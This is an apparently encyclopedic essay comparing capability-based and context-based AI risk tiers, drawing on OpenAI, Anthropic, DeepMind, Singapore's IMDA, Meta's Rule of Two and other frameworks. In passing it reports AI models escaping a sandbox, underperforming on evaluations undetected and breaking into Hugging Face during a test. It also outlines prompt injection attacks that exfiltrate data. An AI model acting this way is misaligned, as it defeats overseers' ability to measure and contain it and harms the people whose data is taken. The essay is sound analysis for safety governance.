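# Deployment environment control in AI risk tiers

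## What a controlled environment is, and what a risk tier does

A risk tier is a category, assigned before a system is put to use, that determines which safety requirements the system must meet. Pathogen laboratories and flammable-gas plants have used such categories for decades, and AI developers and regulators now write their own. But the same AI model can run inside a sealed test machine, inside a company's own systems or on the open internet, and the people who design tiers disagree about how much that difference should count.

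The disagreement matters most for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that uses tools in a loop, planning, acting on an environment and reacting to the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It adds that a word like "plan" describes a pattern of output and does not imply human-like intent.

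Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent can ask whether to fetch the expense policy and then revise its plan. Without tools, the model could read the receipts but could not file the expenses. Besides the model and its tools, an agent has a harness and an operating environment. The harness is the software and instructions that run the agent's loop and set its rules. The operating environment is everything the agent can read, change or reach, along with the people and systems its actions can affect.

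Definitions of an agent vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as working "with little to no human oversight", which would leave out an agent that asks permission at every step. A broader definition that includes such agents is more useful for comparing settings, because the amount of supervision varies between them.

### What a tier is for

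*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that grew out of an expert meeting at Oxford, defines tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards and responses apply. A main reason it gives for deciding early is that a company must then commit to which level of risk is unacceptable and what it will do on reaching that level, and the public can hold it to that commitment. In the memo's made-up example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious harm might both be unacceptable. Applying such cut-offs requires measuring risk precisely enough to place a system on one side or the other.

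The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos handed its internal IT requests to an agent. Before launch, Dayos decided how much freedom the agent would have with each type of request by scoring how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, went into a tier where the agent acts without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

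The model is the same in all three of Dayos's tiers, and a request's tier depends on the task and its consequences. These are context tiers, based on where a system works, for what purpose and with which permissions. Capability tiers instead depend on what the model can do, wherever it is used. Caputo and colleagues note that most risk measurement for advanced AI has so far focused on capabilities, partly because testing a model on a set of tasks is simpler than estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be.

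### The dimensions of environment control

Environment control is the degree to which someone knows what an agent can reach and what can reach the agent, has limited both, and can enforce those limits. Much of it is containment, the use of technical barriers to keep an agent's effects inside a set boundary. A common barrier is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment such as a virtual machine with restricted network access. An environment can be tightly controlled in one respect and loosely controlled in another.

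Network access is the easiest part of a controlled environment to see. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs its cloud tasks with the internet off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. A user can allow access to every site or only to those on an allowlist (a list of permitted sites), and can separately block the types of request used for uploads. OpenAI's ready-made allowlist for downloading software packages has about seventy domains, including github.com. Anyone can publish on GitHub, so even a short allowlist can expose the agent to a lot of outside content. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats permitting a domain as granting the agent every function available there, including any upload function.

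Tools and credentials determine what an agent can do with the systems it reaches. "Affordances" is the general term for the tools, permissions and connections that let a model turn its capabilities into effects. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term more narrowly and treats permissions separately. An agent may be able to connect to a social media site and read it without being authorised to post, or be authorised to post without having a connection. The same distinction applies inside a company, where an agent that can read a database can damage it only if it also has write access.

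Outsiders can also influence an agent by hiding instructions in material it processes, an attack known as prompt injection. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Codex to fix a bug described on a public page, and the description includes a script that sends part of the user's project history to an attacker's server. Cutting off network access would prevent the transfer, but the agent could still read hostile text in a file or an email, so it makes sense to ask separately who can give an agent input. IMDA contrasts an agent that reads only a knowledge base kept by trusted colleagues with one that reads the web.

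Who is exposed to an agent's actions depends on its job as much as on its location. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a deployment environment as the use case together with its technical and institutional context, and lists the criticality of connected systems as a separate factor. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives the example of two AI systems in the same military organisation, one transcribing archive documents and the other working in a targeting system, where a fault could kill people.

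IMDA observes that when an agent books a meeting at the wrong time, it can book another, but an email to a customer can't be unsent and a contract may be binding. Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared irreversible. However, Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is routine. The figure is therefore weak evidence about agents that handle payments or medical records.

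It also matters whether someone can watch the agent and stop it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, lists revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic and shutting down the sandbox as ways to stop an agent. It is harder to judge from the outside how closely people are watching. About 73% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to have a human involved in some way, but that involvement can be minimal. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of the permission requests it showed them, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex, the sandbox sets the technical boundary and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing it.

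A deployment can rank high on one of these dimensions and low on another, so labels such as "internal" and "public" can mislead. Reid and colleagues describe two common patterns from conversations with companies in mid-2026. Agents for staff, such as coding and research assistants, get broad scope because someone can check the output. Agents that face customers get narrow scope and strict guardrails. A typical one answers queries from approved documents and refuses when it finds no relevant source. An internal tool may therefore have powerful credentials while a public chatbot, which any stranger can use, has none.

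Tightening control on one dimension can weaken it on another. When Anthropic ran a desktop agent inside a full virtual machine, the isolation that contained the agent also blocked the customers' security software, and administrators had to rely on logs after the event. A list of controls therefore describes an environment better than a single grade. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a record of which controls are present, how the operator has configured each one, who vouches for it and how it was tested.

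### One coding agent in four settings

A coding agent might be asked to find and repair a fault in a shop's payment software. In this example, the model, harness and instructions stay the same, and only the setting changes.

| | Sealed sandbox | Sandbox with permitted sites | Company's live systems | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network reach** | None | A short list of sites for software packages | The internal network | Any site |
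| **Tools and credentials** | Editor and command line; no credentials | Editor and command line; no credentials | Keys to the code, the release system and the customer database | Browser, email and a cloud account of its own |
| **Who can feed it input** | Whoever sets the task or wrote the copied code | Also anyone who publishes on the listed sites | Staff, and customers whose bug reports reach it | Anyone |
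| **Who is exposed** | Almost nobody | Few people, unless it can upload | The company and its customers | Strangers too |
| **Undoing a mistake** | Delete the machine | Delete the machine; uploads stay out | Restore code and backups; leaked data stays out | Often impossible |
| **Watching and stopping** | Full logs; shut down the machine | Also a log of every web request | Staff can revoke its keys if they notice in time | The owner can stop the agent, but not what it has already sent |

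In the sealed sandbox, the agent works on a copy of the code. It can write a repair and run the tests, and a person then decides whether the repair leaves the sandbox. With access to the list of permitted sites, it can also download the packages that the payment software needs, which brings in text and code from people unknown to the company. In the live systems, it can release the repair to paying customers within minutes, or take the shop offline just as fast. If the company also developed the model, this is internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems before or instead of release to customers. On the open internet, the agent can read the payment provider's documentation, write to its support desk and rent a server to test on.

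The four columns can't be ranked on a single scale. The agent on the open internet has the widest network reach, but without the shop's credentials it may be less dangerous to the shop's customers than the agent inside the live systems, which stays on the building's network.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Safety engineering distinguishes between hazard and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Electropedia's *risk* (2013) records the international standards definition of risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". A capable agent is the same hazard whether it runs in a sealed machine or has live credentials, but the risk is much greater with live credentials.

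Research on natural disasters puts exposure between them: the people, housing and other assets that lie in hazard-prone places, as PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* explains. A flood in an empty valley is a hazard with nothing exposed to it. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), from the United Nations office for disaster risk, adds vulnerability, the susceptibility of the exposed things to damage, and treats risk as a function of all three:

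risk = f(hazard, exposure, vulnerability)

For AI agents, the hazard is what the model could do that causes harm, whether through error, misuse or pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. Exposure is what the model can reach in its setting, and vulnerability is how susceptible those things are to the hazard. Capability evaluations mainly measure the hazard. *The Loss of Control Playbook* defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with good prompting and enough resources, which may differ greatly from what it can do in a given workplace.

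The expected harm from an AI system depends on where it is deployed, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the coding agent issues a destructive command once in 10,000 tasks. In the sealed sandbox, the command ruins a virtual machine worth perhaps $1, so the expected harm is a hundredth of a cent per task. On the live payment system, the same command from the same model might cost $1 million, so the expected harm is $100 per task. If outsiders can also feed the agent instructions, and this makes destructive commands ten times as frequent, the expected harm rises to $1,000 per task. Access to the outside can thus raise both the severity of a failure and its likelihood, and IMDA lists access to external systems under both headings.

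The calculation treats hazard and exposure as independent, which assumes that whoever builds the sandbox decides what the agent can reach. That assumption fails if the agent can break out, because a more capable model would then increase its own exposure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) defines risk as "conditioned on context and controls", so a risk estimate under this definition depends on how well the controls work.

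### The question

Developers already relax some requirements for contained agents. Codex runs routine commands inside its sandbox without asking for approval, and Anthropic offers a closed environment for Claude Code so that the agent can work unattended. A containment credit is a reduction in other safety requirements granted because a system is contained. In these products, the credit removes permission requests. A risk tier might govern much more serious matters: which dangerous-capability tests a model must pass, how closely someone must monitor it, who must approve its use, or whether anyone may use it at all.

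The question is whether a model used in a controlled environment should have different safety requirements from the same model used in an uncontrolled one, and if so, which requirements should differ and by how much. The answer depends on whether containment holds against a capable agent, how much the environment changes the risk while containment holds, and who can verify that the environment is what its operator describes.

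One position is that requirements should depend on what the model can do, wherever it runs. Another is that they should depend on where the agent operates, its purpose and its permissions. A third is that they should depend on both capability and environment, so that the same sandbox would reduce the requirements more for some models than for others.

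## The case for tiering by what the model can do

The companies that build the most advanced models mostly choose safeguards according to a model's dangerous capabilities, and they publish the rules in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have followed. The view behind these frameworks is that a model able to carry out a serious cyberattack keeps that ability wherever it runs, while the barriers around each copy depend on who is running it. A developer can test the model before release but can't inspect every network customers later connect it to.

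### From a threat model to a required safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers only severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

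OpenAI writes a threat model for each of these capabilities, describing how it could lead to severe harm. In cybersecurity, a shortage of skilled labour limits how many attacks criminals can run, and a model that did the work itself would remove that limit.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a goal.

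To place a model in a capability tier, OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of it. Testers use a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available harness. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because better harnesses keep appearing. Automated tests come first, each with a score fixed in advance that signals the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or reviews by outside experts, can follow. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges all the evidence together, so a test score alone doesn't determine the model's tier.

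If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the plausible routes to severe harm in the proposed deployment. For each route, they name a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and the level it must reach. They consider harm from a malicious user separately from harm from a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

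The two thresholds differ mainly in timing. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

### Where the setting already enters

Even in this framework, the requirements for a High model depend partly on where OpenAI will use it. These are the specific requirements that OpenAI lists for each category:

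| High capability in | At all times | Before external deployment | Before large-scale internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | None listed |
| **Cybersecurity** | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
| **AI self-improvement** | Security controls | None listed | None listed |

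The pattern follows from the threat models. Strangers can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so safeguards against misuse can wait until release. A model that can attack computer systems might do damage inside OpenAI without any malicious user, so wide use by staff has its own requirement. OpenAI gives no figure for "large-scale", so the company decides when internal use is large enough to trigger that requirement.

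OpenAI also reviews an existing model again if a significant change in deployment conditions makes the earlier reports out of date. Examples include letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's second version, welcomes the attention to internal deployment. It objects that the safeguards sections generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because OpenAI decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, even though the capability thresholds are fairly specific.

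### The first model rated Critical

The Critical threshold came into use in August 2026. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. In response, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

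By 1 September, OpenAI had firmer evidence. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI rated the model Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient and released it two days later.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 doesn't contain such a standard. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026)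 reported that the rewriting was still under way on 18 August. The capability tier led OpenAI to apply safeguards earlier, during development, as intended, but OpenAI had to work out which safeguards would be enough when it already had the model. OpenAI has since described its safeguards by stage, from research to internal and then external deployment, in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

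Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started from a similar rule. Its AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of pathogen laboratories, were sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to adopt the next set, and it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't do so in time. The company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined.

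Level 3 took effect for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, in this case to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

It proved much harder to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

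The threshold for AI research caused similar trouble. It applied to a model that could do the entire job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic 2026, policy version history). It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so that its safety case wouldn't rest on that judgement alone.

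Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer sets out a series of stricter levels and drops the commitment to pause. Anthropic still commits to at least its level 3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do, but several stronger protections are now recommendations for the whole industry. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that estimates the overall risk based on capabilities, threat models and current safeguards together.

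Williams and Freund report that another reason for the change was Anthropic's incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They were at first rather negative about the new version, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment. They came to see it more favourably because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company won't keep.

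The thresholds were also hard to word. A model meets the new AI research threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Within six weeks, Anthropic had to clarify that "progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.3, in May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

This history is stronger evidence against sharp thresholds than against basing tiers on capability. When the tests were inconclusive, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which is a workable rule if the safeguards are affordable. Tiers based on deployment context would still have the incentive problem, because a company could save money by calling an environment controlled.

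### Google DeepMind's framework and the law

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant threshold. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For advanced AI research capabilities, Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal deployments. Google DeepMind and OpenAI thus both start from capability and then distinguish release from heavy internal use, but their requirements for internal use apply to different capabilities.

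Capability tiers also serve legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the top one repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. Its harm threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, is much lower than the *Preparedness Framework*'s. The governance framework's scope depends partly on legal thresholds for computing power, a rough proxy for capability that a developer knows before running any tests. It covers models that OpenAI has released, and internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

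Three proposals before the US Congress would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer. None was law in early December 2026. They differ in when the government steps in and how much they require of developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so its main trigger depends on both how advanced a model is and whether it is being released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would reach models earlier by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, and would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

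### Why start from capability

A developer sells the same model to thousands of organisations and can't foresee what each will do with it. Permissions also change after release. A company that runs a coding agent in a sealed sandbox may later give it access to the payment system without telling the developer. A tier based on the sandbox would then be out of date, while one based on capability would still apply. OpenAI's rule about changed deployment conditions helps only with changes that OpenAI makes or hears about.

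The argument is strongest for models with downloadable weights. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers, train it to stop refusing and connect it to any tool. The developer can't monitor that copy or close the user's account. Its last real decision is whether to publish the weights. At that point it can know what the model can do, but not the settings in which people will use it. OpenAI therefore adjusts its tests to the access it expects to give, and fine-tunes the model during testing if it plans to release the weights. A regulator could still impose context tiers on a hospital or bank that runs a copy, but this would do little to stop a criminal who downloads one.

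Theft of a model has the same effect as publishing it. This explains why security controls are the one requirement that OpenAI lists for all three categories at High, whether or not it plans a release. However, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Capability tiers also let a developer look for danger before anyone is exposed to it. An operator who waits to see how an agent behaves on a live network learns from accidents, and if the harm is severe, the first accident may be too late. Early tests can still miss things. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon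 models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment tests missed and that appeared when staff used a long-running model. The company paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Because the testers asked for this behaviour, the result doesn't show that Astra tends to do it unprompted. It still makes any tier that depends on a low test score less reliable.

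If safeguards depend on measured capability, underestimating a model's abilities can leave it without safeguards when it is more dangerous than expected. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

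### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

A company could set limits on risk itself, rather than on capabilities. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly specify how much risk is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should play a more direct role.

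Some invented figures show how one could lead to the other. Suppose a company decides that its model may cause at most one additional billion-dollar cyberattack per century, or 0.01 a year, and expects criminals with access to the model to make 50 attempts a year. The largest acceptable increase in the chance that any one attempt succeeds is then:

0.01 ÷ 50 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points

The company's experts would next ask what ability a model would need to help an attacker that much, perhaps the ability to find and exploit a certain class of flaw unaided. That ability becomes the capability threshold. For each later release, testers only need to check whether the model has it, and don't have to estimate the number of criminals again.

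But the 50 attempts are an assumption about the setting. If the company offered the model only to vetted users and expected five attempts a year, the acceptable increase would be 0.2 percentage points, and the threshold could be higher. A capability threshold derived this way contains a fixed guess about who will have access, so it is reasonable for a model headed for general release but too strict for one that will stay under tightly restricted access.

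A recent outside review suggests that capability evidence carries a lot of weight in practice. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

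The review supports using capability as a warning sign. If limited ability is the main reason to think a model is safe, a developer needs to know when that reason no longer applies. But a capability tier can only mark that point. Beyond it, the case for safety has to rest on alignment, monitoring or containment, for which METR found weaker evidence.

### The same model in a sealed machine

The main objection is that tiering by capability alone applies the same rules to a model whether it runs on a sealed machine or a live network. The coding agent's destructive command, for instance, did little harm in the sandbox but serious harm on the payment system. Rules strict enough for the payment system would waste effort in the sandbox, and might discourage people from using sandboxes at all. A rule that halts development could also stop researchers from studying a dangerous model under the safest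 conditions available.

Defenders of capability tiers can reply that the tier determines what a developer must show, and that a sandbox can be part of how the developer shows it. OpenAI lists "System Architecture" among the claims that can support a case for safety, meaning that the model can't cause the harm because it lacks the necessary access. The company would have to back that claim with tests, for instance by attacking the barriers itself or checking whether the model can break through weaker versions of them. How much containment counts toward the case then depends on the evidence that it holds against a model of that ability.

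They can add that a model's capabilities affect how well it can be contained. In its entry for High cyber capability, OpenAI warns that a model that can act autonomously and bypass sandboxing or monitoring might undermine the company's ability to track and limit every other risk. Astra's escape from the browser sandbox is an example of this kind of skill, although a browser sandbox differs from the isolated machines OpenAI uses for testing.

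This second reply works much better for cybersecurity than for biology. Being able to give expert advice on pathogens doesn't make a model better at breaking out of a virtual machine. Running the model offline and limiting access to a few vetted scientists mostly prevents it from helping novices, which is the main route to harm in OpenAI's threat model. OpenAI's requirements reflect this, since its safeguards against biological misuse apply before external deployment.

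Capability tiers also leave out most of the damage that agents can do at work. An agent with write access can wipe a shop's customer database without any exceptional ability, and the damage would fall far below the level of severe harm. Capability tiers also fit some larger risks poorly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that monitoring after deployment may address harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, better than testing the model beforehand. For harms like these, a company needs to know who is using the model, what they are using it for and what it can reach.

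## The case for tiering by where the agent operates

People who favour context tiers want safety requirements to increase with an agent's access to tools, data and systems, because a model can change things only through that access. The idea suits organisations that use agents but don't build models, such as banks and shops. They can rarely test a model for dangerous capabilities, but they decide which passwords the agent gets. Four schemes from 2025 and 2026 turn the idea into working rules, but differ on which part of the agent's environment matters most.

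### Who governs the other agents

Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do. In open environments, agents interact with strangers' agents on public infrastructure, and no authority governs both. A company enters a tier by choosing to deploy there, not because its technology has improved.

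With each step outwards, the company that deploys the agent loses some of its controls:

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracing a fault** | The company logs every agent | Each company logs its own agents; a shared log has to join the records | Nobody can make other agents carry an identity |
| **Undoing an action** | The company restores an earlier state | The other party must cooperate, or the shared rules must allow cancellation | No operator can reverse a failure across platforms |
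| **Testing the whole system** | The company runs all the agents together in a sandbox | The participants have to test jointly | The company can only test its own agent against simulated opponents |
| **Stopping a failure** | The company shuts down any agent | The company stops its own agents; the platform can pause the rest | The company stops its own agents only |

In one example, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. If the deal were between two departments of one company, a manager could cancel the order, but because it took place on a marketplace, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have helped, but only the marketplace could have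 provided one.

An open environment may have no dispute process. The company can cap its agent's spending, treat everything the agent receives as untrusted, and restrict its tools until a hostile stranger can't make it do much. To give the agent more freedom, the company has to rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which are still immature. For example, nobody yet issues widely trusted agent credentials.

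The same coding agent, running the same model, could fall into any of the three tiers depending on where it operates. Claude Code working on one company's software is under singular governance. Agents that contribute to a shared open-source project are under federated governance, because a licence, a contribution agreement and the maintainers' review apply to every contributor. A long-running coding agent that calls unvetted outside services is in an open environment.

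The tiers are more useful for identifying who can act than for deciding how much safety is enough. Reid and colleagues list controls for each kind of failure and let the company choose among them. They also study only failures that arise between two or more agents, so their analysis doesn't cover a single agent that deletes a database by mistake.

A company can also misjudge its tier. A support agent built for human customers leaves singular governance as soon as a customer sends an agent of their own. An attacker can change an agent's tier without any decision by the organisation that deployed it. The security firm Zenity Labs showed this by using a prompt injection to make an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

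### Singapore's list of factors

Singapore's framework covers a wider range of failures. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it at Davos in January as guidance for organisations that deploy agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists five factors for each:

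| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the domain and use case can tolerate | How freely the agent can choose its own steps |
| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems, and who maintains them |
| Range of actions, and whether it can write or only read | Whether an outside party provides or operates the agent |
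| Whether anyone can reverse its actions | Complexity of the whole system |

Some risk factors in an agent's deployment are easy to overlook. An agent that remembers sensitive data between sessions is riskier than one that forgets it. An agent that operates a computer through its screen and browser can do almost anything a person could do there, which is more than a short list of its tools would suggest. A company that buys an agent from a vendor may not be able to see how it handles data.

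Model strength is not among the ten factors, although IMDA notes that the list isn't exhaustive. IMDA also uses "capabilities" to mean the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, rather than what the model could do under ideal conditions.

IMDA separates this range of actions from autonomy, which is the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. Its example is a software engineering agent. In the most restricted version, the agent can list files but needs approval to open one. In the least restricted, it browses the web, writes code and deploys it without asking. Between these, a company might let the agent read any file freely but write nothing, or let it change files and browse the web with approval at every step. A company can therefore give an agent a wider range of actions with less autonomy, or the reverse.

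IMDA gives no weights or cut-offs, so each company has to turn the factors into tiers itself. Dayos did this with its three questions about IT requests. MSD, a drugmaker with 75,000 employees, uses five levels of agency that take account of permissions, human oversight and data. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels a technical review, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and wants it in place before enabling the highest levels. By default, agents built into a vendor's product can work only within that product.

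These tiers are only as reliable as the limits that enforce them. IMDA recommends blocking a tool with access controls rather than prompting the agent not to use it. A company that has to rely on a weaker limit, such as a prompt, should add monitoring or human review.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much narrower and much easier to apply. It deals with prompt injection, which Meta considers an unsolved weakness in all language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

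- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three at once, the agent shouldn't operate on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable way to check them.

The rule works because an attacker needs all three properties to steal data. In Meta's example, a spam message instructs an email assistant to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if the assistant reads the spam, has access to private data, and can send messages on its own. The user can prevent it by removing any one of these conditions. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, run in a test account with no private data, or send a message only after a person has checked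 the draft.

Meta also describes an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems. Its developers want to minimize human approvals, so they give up property A instead. They filter everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and people review material the filter blocked by mistake. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to be permanent because the text from the web is still in the agent's working memory.

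The rule does not cover ordinary mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. The internal coding agent complies with the rule but could still delete production data by accident. Human approval can also fail if users confirm warnings without reading them. The Rule of Two is therefore a good test of whether an agent can run unattended while exposed to one kind of attack, but a company needs separate rules for other risks.

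### A score for each agent

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a scoring scheme for agents that an organisation builds itself. An assessor gives the agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions, such as how many systems it reaches and how sensitive its data is. The highest score sets the tier, so a single 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, and only an agent with 1 on every dimension goes in Tier 1. A separate autonomy rating can raise the tier, and an agent whose user can only watch always goes in Tier 3.

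Tier 1 calls for documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. In Tier 3, the organisation may need outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and board approval.

Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, with 1.5 as the cut-off between Tiers 1 and 2, but it never changes the result because the highest score alone determines the tier. An agent in Tier 1 scores 1 on every dimension. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already rules out Tier 1.

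This is mostly deliberate. Liu and colleagues believe that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. In their examples, a tool that only advises people averages 1.42 but goes in Tier 3, because some tools of this kind handle regulated medical or financial data. They recognise that critics may find the rule too restrictive, and mention a voice tool that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. They reply that flagging such features early leads to better guardrails and more durable products, which may be true, but they offer no data for it.

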